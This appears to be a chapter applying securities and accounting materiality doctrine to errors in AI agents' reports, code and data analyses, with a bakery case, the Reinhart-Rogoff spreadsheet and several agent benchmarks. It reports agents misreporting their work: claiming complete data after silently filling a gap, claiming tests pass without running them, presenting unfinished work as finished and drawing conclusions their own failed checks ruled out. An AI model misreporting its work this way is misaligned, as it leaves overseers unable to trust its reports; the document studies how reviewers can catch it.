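The importance of a missing fact depends partly on what else the reader knows. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The SEC's staff apply the same idea to errors in accounts, where the mix includes both the size of the error and the circumstances in which people read the figure.

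Suppose the bakery's agent gets the depot's cost right this time, at £6.41 a delivery, and recommends the carrier at £6.20. But the carrier's contract adds a fuel surcharge of 8 per cent to every invoice, which brings the price to £6.70 and makes the carrier about £41,000 a year more expensive than the depot. Leaving the surcharge out of the memo looks plainly material, but that judgement can change depending on what else the director has read or been told.

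### What the director already knows

If the director negotiated the surcharge last week, a sentence mentioning it would add little, just as the two chairmanships in *TSC* may have added little to what shareholders already knew.

But the memo also compares the two prices incorrectly. The director delegated this calculation and may assume that £6.20 includes the surcharge. So the recommendation is still a material error, even though the director knows the fact that would correct it.

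The total mix carries over well to agents, but an agent has a harder time than a company knowing what the mix contains. A company can look up much of what investors know because it is public, while some of what the director knows comes from phone calls and meetings the agent has no record of. An agent that isn't sure whether the director knows about the surcharge should mention it, since one line takes the director only a few seconds to read.

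A surcharge that appears only in the execution trace is not part of the mix, since nobody expects the director to open it.

### Facts buried in a long report

Now suppose the memo does give the surcharge, but on page 30, in a table of vehicle types. The IASB's definition of materiality covers this case because it includes obscured information. A company can obscure something by describing it vaguely, scattering the facts about it across a report, or surrounding it with so much trivial detail that readers can't tell what matters.

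This idea also applies to agents, and may matter more for them, because a long report takes a company staff time, while an agent can write 40 pages almost as easily as two. A reviewer should ask whether a director reading the memo with ordinary care would come across the surcharge before deciding. If the recommendation is on page 1 and the surcharge is on page 30, the director probably wouldn't. A reviewer who checks only whether the surcharge appears somewhere will still approve the memo.

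The answer can be different if the reader is another AI agent. A purchasing agent that reads every page will find the surcharge even if the memo obscures it from a person, but the agent may still fail to connect a table of vehicle types with the price on page 1.

### Specific and boilerplate warnings

American courts apply a doctrine called "bespeaks caution" to forecasts. If a company issues a forecast with specific warnings about what could make it wrong, a court may find that the forecast could not have misled a reasonable investor. Boilerplate warnings that would suit almost any forecast do not protect the company. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) has similarly said that investors read statements of opinion in light of the surrounding text, including hedges and disclaimers.

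The bakery's agent could add either of these warnings to its memo:

- "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information."
- "The £6.20 excludes any fuel surcharge, because the carrier did not attach its surcharge schedule. A surcharge above 3.4 per cent would make the depot cheaper."

The director learns from the warning about the schedule what to ask for and which answers would change the recommendation. If the agent had no access to the schedule, I would no longer call the missing 8 per cent a material error, because the director can find it out with a phone call. The general warning about AI would appear on a flawless memo too, so it gives the director no information about this one.

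The doctrine needs some adjustment for agents. Courts apply it to forecasts, and a company can't use it to excuse a false statement about its present situation. That is reasonable because a company can usually check its own affairs. An agent may be unable to check a present fact, such as the terms of a document nobody gave it, so a specific warning should count there too. The warning should not count if the document was in the agent's folder.

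A specific warning can also mislead. If the agent has read in the schedule that a fuel surcharge applies but writes that "a fuel surcharge may apply", it presents a certainty as a possibility.

### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that had not discussed a new regulation in its public offering documents. Macquarie owned terminals that stored liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains nearly 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted the regulation, which would limit the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5 per cent by 2020. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41 per cent.

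An investor, Moab, sued under the main American rule against securities fraud. The rule forbids false statements and the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's statements from misleading. The Court held unanimously that this second part covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. The Court's example is a seller who mentions two possible new roads near a property but not a third that might run through it. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing about the subject, and nothing in the circumstances gives the silence a particular meaning. If a child eats a whole cake, the Court explained, telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, and not mentioning it at all is a pure omission.

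The price of £6.20 is a half-truth if the memo leaves out the surcharge. If the agent has also read that the carrier will close its nearest warehouse next year, leaving that out is closer to a pure omission, because the memo doesn't discuss whether the carrier can do the job.

The exemption for pure omissions should not carry over to agents. The Court decided what investors can sue for under a rule against fraud, not whether the sulphur limit was important to them. It contrasted this rule with section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling securities to the public. Under section 11, a company can be liable for leaving out a required fact even if it said nothing on the subject. An agent is in a similar position because the principal has asked it for something. An agent asked for advice on hiring a carrier is expected to provide evidence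 that the carrier can deliver the bread, so silence about the warehouse can be material.

The distinction still helps a reviewer, because the two faults need different checks. The reviewer can find a half-truth by taking each important claim in the memo and asking what would qualify it. Finding a pure omission requires going back to the brief and working out what a complete answer would cover. A reviewer who starts from the memo can easily miss the warehouse, because no sentence in the memo leads to it.

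### Opinions that imply a basis

Agents often state conclusions as beliefs. The leading U.S. case on such statements is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued as well.

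The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead readers about its basis. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, investors may be misled, because they would expect some meaningful legal inquiry. The same is true if its lawyers advised the opposite. A company does not have to report every doubt, however. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, leaving out the junior lawyer's doubt would not necessarily make the opinion misleading, even if the doubt proved right.

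Suppose a software company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing program, and the agent writes, "I believe the tests pass." A reasonable developer would take this to mean that the agent had run the tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the results. If it hadn't, the sentence is misleading in the same way as the legal opinion given without consulting a lawyer. If it ran them and two failed, the sentence is worse. But if they all passed and the agent then corrected a typo in a comment, which the computer ignores, the sentence is fair.

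The developer has to decide whether to release the code. Anyone who knew that the agent had not run the tests would run them first, so the omission is material even if the tests would have passed.

Wording also affects what a reader infers. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more detailed investigation than a stated belief that there is enough stock to meet demand. Similarly, "I believe all 212 tests pass" suggests more checking than "the code should work", and general praise suggests even less. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) explains that courts usually consider a company's claims immaterial if they are too vague to prove true or false, such as the claim that China is a "great growth market". A developer has equally little reason to rely on an agent's claim that its own fix is "robust".

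Justice Scalia disagreed with the majority. He argued that an opinion implies only that the speaker considered its basis sufficient, because people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough. This is persuasive when a jeweller values a diamond, because the jeweller's training and reputation give customers a reason to trust the jeweller's standards. A developer has less reason to trust an agent's standards, which may vary from one task to the next.

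The majority's approach therefore applies better to agents, because it depends on what the reader would reasonably expect. The part of *Omnicare* about sincerity is harder to apply because it is difficult to establish what an agent believes, or whether it believes anything. However, the execution trace shows whether the agent ran the tests.

Scalia also mocked the idea that companies would have to write "in my highly tentative estimation" to be safe. But the majority said they could instead disclose the basis for the opinion. An agent can do this by writing "I have not run the tests", which is more useful to the developer than more hedging.

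### Why 5 per cent is only a first step

Many accountants have used a rule of thumb that an error below 5 per cent is immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, the SEC's staff considered a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4 per cent. Its managers and auditor had concluded that the errors were immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5 per cent. The staff rejected this reasoning. They accept that accountants can use the rule to make a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but the accountants must then consider all the relevant circumstances.

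For example, if the carrier charges £6.20 with no surcharge and the agent reports the depot's cost as £6.19 instead of £6.41, the error is less than 4 per cent but still reverses the recommendation.

The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not a formal rule of the Commission. It was still on the SEC's official list, *Staff Accounting Bulletins*, in April 2026. The list marked a 2022 bulletin on crypto-assets as rescinded but had no such note for this one. A 2006 bulletin, No. 108, added guidance on how to quantify misstatements.

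A large figure is not automatically material either. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures* (2026) reports a March talk on new tax disclosures by the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl. He told lawyers that a company has to share only the material details, even when its taxes exceed the numerical thresholds in the accounting rules.

SEC staff name nine considerations that may make a small error material, and add that a volatile share price can help show what investors care about. The table gives a possible equivalent of each in an agent's work.

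| Consideration in the bulletin | Small error in an agent's work | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely, or is an estimate | A count of past orders is 2 per cent too high, though the database gives the exact number | Yes |
| The error masks a change in earnings or another trend | A chart shows orders rising by 1 per cent when they fell by 1 per cent | Yes |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | A report gives punctual deliveries as 95.1 per cent instead of 94.8, when the bakery's target is 95 | Yes, if the principal has a target |
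| It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | A new delivery route appears to make £300 a month when it loses £200 | Yes |
| It concerns an important part of the business | A minor fault affects the one function the developer said customers depend on | Yes |
| It affects compliance with regulations | A driver's day appears as 8.9 hours instead of 9.1, when the legal limit is 9 | Yes |
| It affects compliance with a loan or other contract | A service's availability appears as 99.91 per cent instead of 99.88, when the contract promises 99.9 | Yes |
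| It increases managers' pay | The agent receives no pay, though its vendor might charge for each completed task | None for the agent |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | A summary of expenses lists a £200 bribe as stationery | Yes |
| The share price is likely to react | A private memo has no market price | None |

Most of the considerations that carry over involve a threshold, such as a break-even point, a target or a legal limit. A small error matters if it puts a figure on the wrong side of the threshold. When the principal has not said which thresholds matter, an agent can search the brief, the contract and the relevant regulations for numbers close to its results. It should then check those results more carefully than the rest.

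Precision also matters because the fault that caused an error in an exact figure may have affected other figures. A count of past orders that is 2 per cent out means that something went wrong in the counting, while a sales forecast that is 2 per cent out may be excellent.

A concealed bribe is material even if the sum is trivial, because the principal has a legal decision to make as well as a financial one.

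The staff also limit how far errors can cancel out. If a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. Decision loss, by contrast, is zero if offsetting errors lead to the right choice. The staff's approach is safer for a deliverable that several people will use, because one of them may use only the revenue figure. It also helps with small errors that are material only in combination.

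### A scheme that combines nature and value

The SEC's staff give no formula for weighing the nature of an error against the money involved. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, tried one on a related problem. Gomes advises an internal control unit in Brasília that reviews public contracts and payments. Its staff used commercial AI models to help draft reports, and people reviewed every draft. Gomes's scheme, devised to estimate possible savings, grades the recommendations in 122 of the unit's reports from 2025. It is not the unit's official classification, and it measures faults in contracts and payments, not errors made by the AI models.

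| Nature of the fault | Example | Materiality grade | Assumed chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Poor documentation | Null | 0% |
| Legal compliance | Expired certificate | Low, medium or high | 5% |
| Quantitative anomaly | Duplicate payment | Medium or high | 25% |
| Material irregularity | Signs of fraud | High | 50% |

The table gives the chances for the central scenario. To estimate the loss a recommendation might prevent, the scheme multiplies the value at risk by the chance of a loss and by a weight for the grade. The weight is 1 for high, 0.75 for medium, 0.5 for low and 0 for null.

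Suppose a report identifies a duplicate payment of $10,000, graded high. The payment scores $10,000 × 0.25 × 1 = $2,500. An expired certificate that could invalidate a $100,000 contract, also graded high, scores $100,000 × 0.05 × 1 = $5,000. The certificate scores higher because the scheme counts the whole contract as at risk.

Signs of fraud receive a high grade whatever the amount, much as the SEC's staff treat a concealed crime as potentially material at any size. But the score multiplies that grade by the amount at risk, so a small fraud still scores low. A fraud that puts only $200 at risk scores $100, a fiftieth of the certificate's score, and a reviewer working down a list sorted by score would reach it last. Anyone adapting the scheme to agents' errors should keep the grade and the money in separate columns, and look at every high-grade error before sorting the rest by value.

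The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Under the scheme, an estimated $43.7 million was at risk, $40.4 million of it from legal compliance problems. The recommendations could prevent an estimated $2.8 million in losses, within a range of $1.1 million to $5.2 million. Gomes set the chances of a loss by judgement, and nobody tracked whether managers followed the recommendations. None of the 122 reports fell into the fraud category, so the most serious category is untested.

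The scheme grades each recommendation by its content, not by the report's overall verdict, because a report that approves a contract can still identify a serious fault. This rule is useful whatever the numbers. A reviewer likewise shouldn't assume that a memo with the right recommendation has no material errors.

### When an agent conceals a failed step

The SEC's staff treat intent as potentially strong evidence that a small error is material, though they do not think intent itself makes the error material. Managers who adjust profits on purpose presumably expect the adjustment to matter to investors. The staff also think investors would care about the practice itself, because management would be choosing a margin of error for every profit figure.

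A deliberate error can be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because American companies must also keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail". What is reasonable depends partly on the cost of correcting an error. The staff quote a former SEC chairman's remark that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". But if an error is cheap to correct, a company will rarely have a good reason to leave it. An agent that notices a misspelt street name should therefore correct it, even though no decision depends on the spelling.

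Suppose the bakery's agent fails to load the March orders. It fills the gap with the average of February and April, and writes in the memo that the analysis covers "all twelve months of orders". The average happens to be off by only 40 orders, which changes the cost per delivery by less than a penny. The error in the cost is immaterial, but it is less clear whether the false statement is immaterial too.

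The staff's argument from intent only weakly supports calling the error material. An agent may write "all twelve months" only because the request included that period, or because its training favoured reports that sound complete. The *Therasense* court's argument about false affidavits applies poorly to agents for the same reason.

The stronger argument is about the agent's practice of filling gaps without reporting them. If an agent does this, the director can't tell which of its figures come from data and which are invented. The next gap might be December, when a bakery's orders could be far from the average of the months on either side. Besides the lease, the director is deciding how much of the memo to check and whether to use the agent again. The false statement bears directly on those decisions, so a reasonable director would want to know about it even though the cost is almost exactly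 right.

Agents sometimes present unfinished work as finished. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom with only a crude 3D model behind it. A reviewer who can't open the underlying files may approve such work.

An agent that tries three ways to open a file before one works doesn't need to report the failed attempts if it eventually loads the right data. Agents fail at small steps all the time, and a memo that listed every failure would bury the warnings that matter. If the agent uses a substitute, it should say so, and the substitution can then be judged by its likely effect, like any other caveat. The serious error is to describe a step as done in the deliverable when it was not.

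Even then, I would treat materiality as a strong presumption, not an automatic rule. If the agent falsely claims to have put the memo in the company's usual font, the director can see the font and will still check the figures just as carefully. The presumption should hold whenever the claim concerns something the reader would otherwise have checked, such as whether the data is complete or the result of a test.

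The reviewer doesn't need to settle whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. The SEC's staff are more lenient about insignificant errors that arise from systems and recurring processes than about deliberate ones. That distinction suits agents poorly, because an agent's false reports may come from a recurring process that nobody intended. Such a process can affect every memo the agent writes, which makes it more serious than a lie about one figure.

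The execution trace is the best place to look for such a habit. A reviewer can search it for error messages and check whether the memo accounts for each failure that changed the work. In the bakery's case, the failed attempt to load March would show that "all twelve months" was false, without anyone recounting the orders.

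## Errors in data analyses that change the conclusion

Data analysis is closer to a company's accounts than any other work agents do. Someone compares one figure with another and makes a decision. A reviewer can also often recompute the figure to see how an error affected the conclusion.

Psychologists already sort misreported numbers this way. Psychology papers often report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. Papers usually print the p-value beside the statistics used to calculate it, so a program called statcheck can recalculate it automatically. Statcheck marks a p-value as inconsistent if it doesn't match the other statistics, and as grossly inconsistent if the mismatch also changes whether the result is significant. For example, printing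 .03 when the correct value is .02 is an inconsistency, while printing .04 when the correct value is .06 is a gross inconsistency.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found results it could read in 16,695 of them. Of those, 49.6 per cent had at least one inconsistent p-value, but only 12.9 per cent had a gross inconsistency, meaning one that could have changed a statistical conclusion. Among the individual p-values, 9.7 per cent were inconsistent and 1.4 per cent were grossly inconsistent, or about one in seven of the inconsistent ones.

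The rule is cruder than the reasonable-user test because it applies the same threshold for every reader. Someone deciding whether to pay for a larger trial might care a great deal whether a p-value is .04 or .0001, but statcheck doesn't classify reporting one instead of the other as a gross error. It also doesn't distinguish a paper's main hypothesis from a minor check, such as whether a sad film made the participants sad, or identify which of the printed numbers is wrong. If an author types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for a test statistic, statcheck reports a gross inconsistency even though the p-value and the conclusion are correct. A gross inconsistency is a good reason to check a result, but someone still has to judge whether it matters.

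### Which error would a finance minister care about?

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a short paper on government debt and economic growth. They sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies into four groups by the size of each country's public debt. Growth averaged 2.8 per cent a year when debt was between 60 and 90 per cent of GDP, and −0.1 per cent when it was higher. George Osborne, then the UK's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, often cited their work.

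Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, obtained the working spreadsheet and recalculated the −0.1 per cent as 2.2 per cent. They found four problems:

- **A spreadsheet slip.** A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- **Missing years.** The calculation omitted several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, all with debt above 90 per cent.
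- **Weighting by country.** Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's high-debt years, then averaged the countries. Britain's 19 years at 2.4 per cent therefore counted no more than New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, at −7.6 per cent.
- **A copying error.** New Zealand's −7.6 became −7.9 in the summary sheet.

The table gives the results for different combinations of these problems. The first row uses all the available years and counts each one equally.

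| Problems in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90 per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Slip only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Country weighting only | 1.9% |
| Slip and missing years | 1.7% |
| Slip and country weighting | 1.4% |
| Missing years and country weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

Each of the first three problems lowers the growth estimate by 0.3 points on its own, but the missing years and the weighting together lower it by 1.9, because of New Zealand. Growth in its five high-debt years averages 2.6 per cent, which doesn't distort the result under either weighting. With four of those years missing, only 1951 is left, when growth was terrible. Weighting countries equally gives that single year an eighth of the total weight, instead of the 1/96 it would get if all years counted equally.

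Each problem's share of the change therefore depends on the order of the corrections. Averaged over all six possible orders, the slip accounts for about 0.3 points, the missing years for 0.9 and the weighting for 1.0. The copying error accounts for the remaining 0.1.

Suppose a finance minister is deciding whether to cut spending to keep debt below 90 per cent of GDP. If growth is −0.1 per cent a year, the economy will be 1 per cent smaller after ten years. Correcting the formula that dropped five countries raises growth to 0.3 per cent, which would make the economy 3 per cent larger. The minister would see stagnation either way, so the error probably isn't material to this decision. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, called its numerical consequences "relatively minor". The minister might still want to know about the error, because it suggests that nobody checked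 the spreadsheet carefully.

The missing years matter more, because restoring them raises growth from about zero to 1.4 per cent even with the slip and the weighting left in place. Reinhart and Rogoff also kept the same postwar years for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four. Rogoff replies that they left out observations with unresolved data problems, and that their longer series, which goes back to the 1800s, used every available year. That may be a good reason, but according to Herndon and colleagues the paper never mentioned the omission, so a minister could not weigh it.

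The weighting is harder to call an error. Rogoff defends it as normal in international finance, because it stops one country's peculiarities from dominating and allows for the similarity between a country's successive years. Herndon and colleagues accept that Britain's 19 years may not deserve 19 times the weight of New Zealand's one. But under this method, a single year in one small country, New Zealand, pulled the average down from 1.2 per cent for the other six countries to the published −0.1 per cent. A minister would want to know that before relying on the published figure, whichever weighting is better.

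The paper also gave the minister a median growth rate for the same high-debt years of 1.6 per cent, which Rogoff describes as the favoured estimate, and an average of 1.7 per cent for the longer period. Anyone who read all of these had reason to doubt the −0.1. However, the paper's summary said that average growth was "several percent lower" above the 90 per cent mark. In the recalculation by Herndon and colleagues it is one point lower, at 2.2 per cent against 3.2. The difference between several points and one is material to a minister weighing the harm of debt against the harm of spending cuts.

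None of these corrections shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt. The minister would also need to know that, but averages could not establish it even if the spreadsheet had no errors.

### What agents compute and what they report

An analysis can contain an invalid calculation without misleading anyone, if its author recognises the problem and doesn't use the result. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, measured how often agents do this. They tested 13 models on 97 simulated industrial projects based on Lean Six Sigma, a method that manufacturers use to improve quality. Most steps depend on the result of an earlier check. For instance, an agent should confirm that a machine is running steadily before calculating how comfortably the parts it makes stay within their size limits. If the machine isn't running steadily, the calculation combines measurements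 taken under different conditions and the result means little.

Each check that failed in one version of a project passed in another, so an agent couldn't do well by always continuing or always stopping. At these matched points, the agents chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when they should have continued, but only 19 per cent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the wrong choices, the execution trace shows that the agent ran the check correctly, the check failed, and the agent then ran the analysis that the check had ruled out.

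These percentages come from a program that reads the execution trace and counts an error whenever the agent runs a forbidden calculation, even if the agent never relies on the result. Peng and colleagues therefore asked three certified experts to review a sample of reports from 11 of the agents, without knowing which agent had written which. They estimated from the experts' majority verdicts that the agents relied on invalid evidence in their reports at 47 per cent of the points where they should have stopped. The sample was small, and the interval around this estimate runs from 31 to 61 per cent.

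The two counts differ mainly because agents often withheld or replaced an invalid result. Agents wrongly continued at 32 points in the sample. In 17 of these cases, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a forbidden action in its report. In the other 15, it left the result out, kept the necessary warning or used an acceptable alternative.

Three of the reports show how much the wording matters. Each used Ppk, an index of how well a process stays within its limits.

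- One gave a Ppk of 1.545, but repeated that the measuring gauge had failed its check and declined to draw a conclusion about the current process.
- Another introduced a Ppk of 0.60 with a warning that the process was unstable. Its summary then dropped the warning and presented 0.60 as the plant's long-term performance.
- A third calculated a Ppk of 2.252137 while the measurement problem was still unresolved, then made that number the standard the plant had to maintain.

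A plant manager could safely use the first report. The second would mislead a manager who read only the summary, and the third could lead the plant to reject a good process.

The reasonable-user test should use the count based on reports, because the manager acts on the report. That count also includes errors the trace count misses. The experts read 20 reports from points where the agent was right to continue, and six of those reports contained claims stronger than the evidence supported. The trace is still useful for finding faults and judging an agent's habits, since an agent that regularly runs invalid calculations has to catch every one before it writes the report.

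The experts judged whether the method allowed a conclusion, not whether a manager would care about it, so even the 47 per cent is not a count of material errors. Reports recommended a forbidden action at an estimated 24 per cent of these points. That figure is closer to a count of affected decisions, though a false conclusion can also affect a decision nobody mentioned.

The benchmark's rules are also stricter than normal practice. In a collection of 155 real projects, only 16 of 63 gauge studies applied a criterion that the benchmark enforces. In one simulated project the gauge scored 4.82 on that criterion, which requires 5, and two of the three experts thought the shortfall too small to rule out a rough analysis. A reasonable manager might well agree with those two.

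Clearer instructions helped some agents stop when they should. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified stop would count as finishing the task, the rate at which GPT-6 Astra correctly stopped rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but the rate at which it correctly continued fell from 82 to 67 per cent. A manager also loses useful information when an agent abandons a sound analysis.

### Silent errors are common, but not equally serious

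Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that answer 30 questions from the European Union's official statistics. One type of question asked for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Among the programs that ran and produced an answer in the required format, 64.8 per cent gave a wrong one. When the model also received a description of the dataset's codes and units, the rate fell to 33.3 per cent. It fell to about 21 per cent when the model could try again after a program failed. Adding error messages to the retries didn't help, perhaps because a program that selects the wrong population usually runs without an error.

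The types of error changed along with the rate. Without the description, 39 of the 46 silent errors came from wrong filters, such as using the total population instead of the labour force. Errors like these, and like the bakery agent's failure to exclude cancelled orders, can easily reverse a comparison. In the best condition, only three of the 18 silent errors came from wrong filters, while 13 involved the form of the answer or its unit.

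A wrong unit can be trivial or serious. If unemployment falls from 8 to 6 per cent, it has fallen by two percentage points. A report that it fell by "2 per cent" could lead a reader to think it is now 7.84 per cent. But a reader who can see both rates will probably understand what the agent meant.

Some apparent errors affect no reader. In Necula's first experiment, the scoring program rejected rankings that labelled each country "geo" instead of "code", and amounts whose unit appeared as an official Eurostat code instead of in words. The instructions mentioned neither requirement, and this omission lowered one condition's measured accuracy by 23.4 points, although many of the rejected answers had exactly the right figures.

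*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system designed to prevent silent errors by checking an agent's data operations, which it can reject. Over 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR, an earlier agent, made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289. Silent errors made up 41.8 per cent of the results DS-STAR delivered and 28.1 per cent of those RADAR delivered.

This is a real improvement, but it doesn't follow that RADAR prevented 29 per cent of the harm. In one task, an earlier agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced 25 rows. Anyone expecting five rows would notice the mistake. In another task, an agent lost a whole year of data when it combined two tables, which is much harder to spot.

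RADAR mostly reduced errors in how agents transform data, which fell from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent of delivered results. Errors in the data they select fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent. Selecting the wrong period or group of customers usually produces a believable number, so the remaining errors may be harder for a principal to notice than the ones RADAR removed.

Yan and colleagues also looked for silent errors only in runs that scored zero, so their count excludes analyses that earned partial credit, even if the principal needed the part that was wrong.

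Neither study tied its questions to decisions, so neither can show how many of the errors were material. A benchmark could measure this by adding a simple decision to each question. For example, if a company would open an office only where youth unemployment is above 15 per cent, reporting 22 per cent as 20 would not change its decision, but reporting 16 per cent as 14 would.

### Correct the error and run the analysis again

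A reviewer who has found an error in a particular analysis can test its importance directly:

1. Write down the threshold, which is the figure at which the principal would choose differently.
2. Correct the error where it first occurred, and rerun every calculation that depends on it.
3. Compare the new conclusion with the threshold.
4. If there are several errors, correct each one separately, then correct them all together.

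In the bakery's original memo, excluding the cancelled orders raises the depot's cost from £6.00 to £6.41, above the carrier's £6.20, so the recommendation changes. The decision loss is about £31,000 a year.

The reviewer should set the threshold before rerunning the analysis, because someone who has seen the new result may be tempted to choose a threshold that makes the error look harmless.

Correcting only the visible number is risky because an early mistake can spread. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models series of about 33 related requests on the same data. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first tenth of a series and the last. Between 52 and 69 per cent of the failures were errors carried over from earlier steps or mistakes in tracking earlier definitions and results. If the bakery's agent used the wrong order count in a chart, a forecast and a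 staffing plan, the reviewer has to rerun all three.

The fourth step is necessary because errors that look minor individually can have a large effect together. If someone started with the fully corrected debt figures and put the three main problems back one at a time, each would change growth by only 0.3 points. Putting all three back at once lowers growth from 2.2 per cent to zero.

An error that doesn't cross the threshold may still be material, like the overstated revenue in the product launch, so the reviewer should report both the corrected figure and whether the recommendation still holds.

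This procedure needs the original data and code. Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce the debt results from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, because the site did not specify the exact series, years and methods. They succeeded only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. An agent can supply its data and a script with every analysis with almost no extra effort, and the bakery should ask for both.

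### When several choices are defensible

Rerunning an analysis gives a clear answer only if the correct version is clear. Suppose 6,000 of the bakery's 10,000 cancelled orders were cancelled after the van had left. The van still made those trips, so an analyst could reasonably count them as deliveries. That would make 151,000 deliveries at £6.16 each, and the depot would again be cheaper than the carrier.

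The bakery should count late cancellations only if the carrier charges for them, because it would then pay for those trips anyway. The reviewer can settle the matter by reading the contract or calling the carrier.

Sometimes no such fact is available. The table gives several estimates of how much slower growth is when debt is above 90 per cent of GDP than when it is between 60 and 90. The middle three rows come from Reinhart and Rogoff's own corrections in *Errata* (2013). They kept their weighting by country, but added two of New Zealand's missing years and tried two different series for its GDP.

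| Version | Gap in average growth | Gap in median growth |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Slip corrected | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| New Zealand years added, original GDP series | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| New Zealand years added, alternative GDP series | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Herndon and colleagues, every year counted equally | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The two series differ by a year on when a boom in New Zealand turned into a bust, and Reinhart and Rogoff did not think the evidence clearly favoured either date. That difference alone changes the gap in average growth by more than a percentage point.

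Whether this matters depends on the minister's threshold. A minister who would cut spending only if high debt reduced growth by at least two percentage points would act on the published average, or on the average with the slip corrected, but not on any of the other estimates. For that minister, the problems beyond the slip are material, whichever of the other estimates is best. A minister who would act at half a point has a harder decision, because it could depend on the timing of New Zealand's boom.

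Herndon and colleagues hold that a major finding should not depend on which reasonable method is used. An agent can apply the same standard to its own work. If every reasonable choice leads to the same recommendation, the agent can make one and mention it briefly. Otherwise, it should tell the principal beside the main figure that the recommendation depends on the choice. Leaving a reader unaware that a conclusion depends on weighting by country can be a material omission, even though the weighting itself is not an error.

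Rerunning the analysis doesn't show which choices are reasonable, so someone still has to decide. Even a small analysis may involve dozens of choices, and a determined critic can keep trying combinations until one reverses the result. The reviewer should therefore list the reasonable alternatives, ideally with someone who knows the subject, before running any of them, and then report all the results to the principal.

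## Errors in code, which take effect without being read

Code can do harm without anyone relying on a statement, whereas a false figure in a company's accounts does harm only after someone relies on it. If a fault in a bakery's ordering program loses an order, the customer gets no bread, even though they have never read the program and perhaps nobody at the bakery has either.

Caveats also work less well for code. A director who reads in a memo that its data are two months old can allow for that. But a comment in the ordering program warning that two orders saved at the same instant may overwrite each other doesn't stop the program from losing orders. The warning helps only if it reaches someone who can fix the program or decide not to run it.

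The analogy does hold for what an agent writes about its code. Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed change with a description. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges the change into the shared code or refuses it. The description can mislead the maintainer much as a company's report can mislead an investor. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to speed up slow code. Nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

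### Two ways to adapt the test

A maintainer test applies the reasonable-user standard to the decision to merge, deploy or extend code. A fault is material if a reasonable maintainer who knew of it would no longer accept the code. Under a consequence test, materiality depends on the harm the fault is likely to do, regardless of what anyone would decide.

Suppose an agent writes the bakery's ordering program with four faults:

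- **A misleading name.** A variable called "price_with_tax" holds the price before tax, although the program's calculations all treat it correctly.
- **A race condition.** This is a fault whose effect depends on which of two overlapping operations finishes first. If two shops save orders at the same instant, one order may vanish without an error message.
- **A security hole in an unused module.** The module would let wholesale customers log in, but anyone could read another customer's orders by changing a number in the web address. The bakery has not switched it on.
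- **A costly design.** The program assumes throughout that the bakery has one depot, so adding another next year would mean rewriting much of it.

| Fault | Would a reasonable maintainer still take the code? | Likely harm when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading name | Yes, perhaps after renaming the variable | None |
| Race condition | Depends on how often it loses data, and how much | Probability multiplied by loss |
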